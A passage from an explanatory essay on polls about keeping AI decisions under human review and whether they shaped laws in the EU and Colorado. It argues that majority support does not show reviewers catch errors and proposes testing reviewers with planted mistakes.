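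The October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, in which 8 in 10 Americans wanted AI kept under human control, came after these disclosures. But that figure alone does not show a rise, and it cannot be compared with Annenberg's results because the questions differ. A third Annenberg wave with the same question would be a better test, although the midterm elections in November could also have affected the answers.

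### Public opinion in lawmaking

There is little evidence that polls have led lawmakers to require human review. The European Union gave practical reasons for postponing Article 14. Colorado limited its right to human review after warnings about staff time. The deliberative poll on Colorado's law took place after the law was enacted.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveys Americans about legislators' proposals. Voice of the People (2025) reports that eight in ten Americans, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, favoured requiring AI systems to pass a government test before they make decisions that greatly affect people. According to the University of Maryland, 78% supported government audits of systems already in use, almost the same as in 2024.

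In these cases, the proposals came before the polls, so the majorities cannot explain why legislators made them. The polls can still help a legislator defend a bill, but the majorities supported government tests and audits, which are forms of regulation. That is a different demand from having a human review every refused loan, for which the British figures on appeals would be more relevant evidence.

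Support for human review, even from a large majority, does not show that reviewers catch mistakes. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 81% wanted both an AI and a human to read medical scans, but they had no way of knowing how often the human would correct the AI.

Lawmakers can argue that voters may want a human reviewer more for accountability than for accuracy, and that a poll is a sensible way to find out. That argument doesn't hold when they present the reviewer as a protection against errors. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, 13.6% of testers refused a planted dangerous command. If a bank's reviewers did no better at catching wrong refusals, they would correct about 7 of every 50.

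A law could deal with this by requiring banks to put known errors into the files their reviewers see and report how many the reviewers catch. Public opinion could then help decide which applicants have a right to a reviewer, and the tests would show which banks need to train their reviewers better or give them more time.
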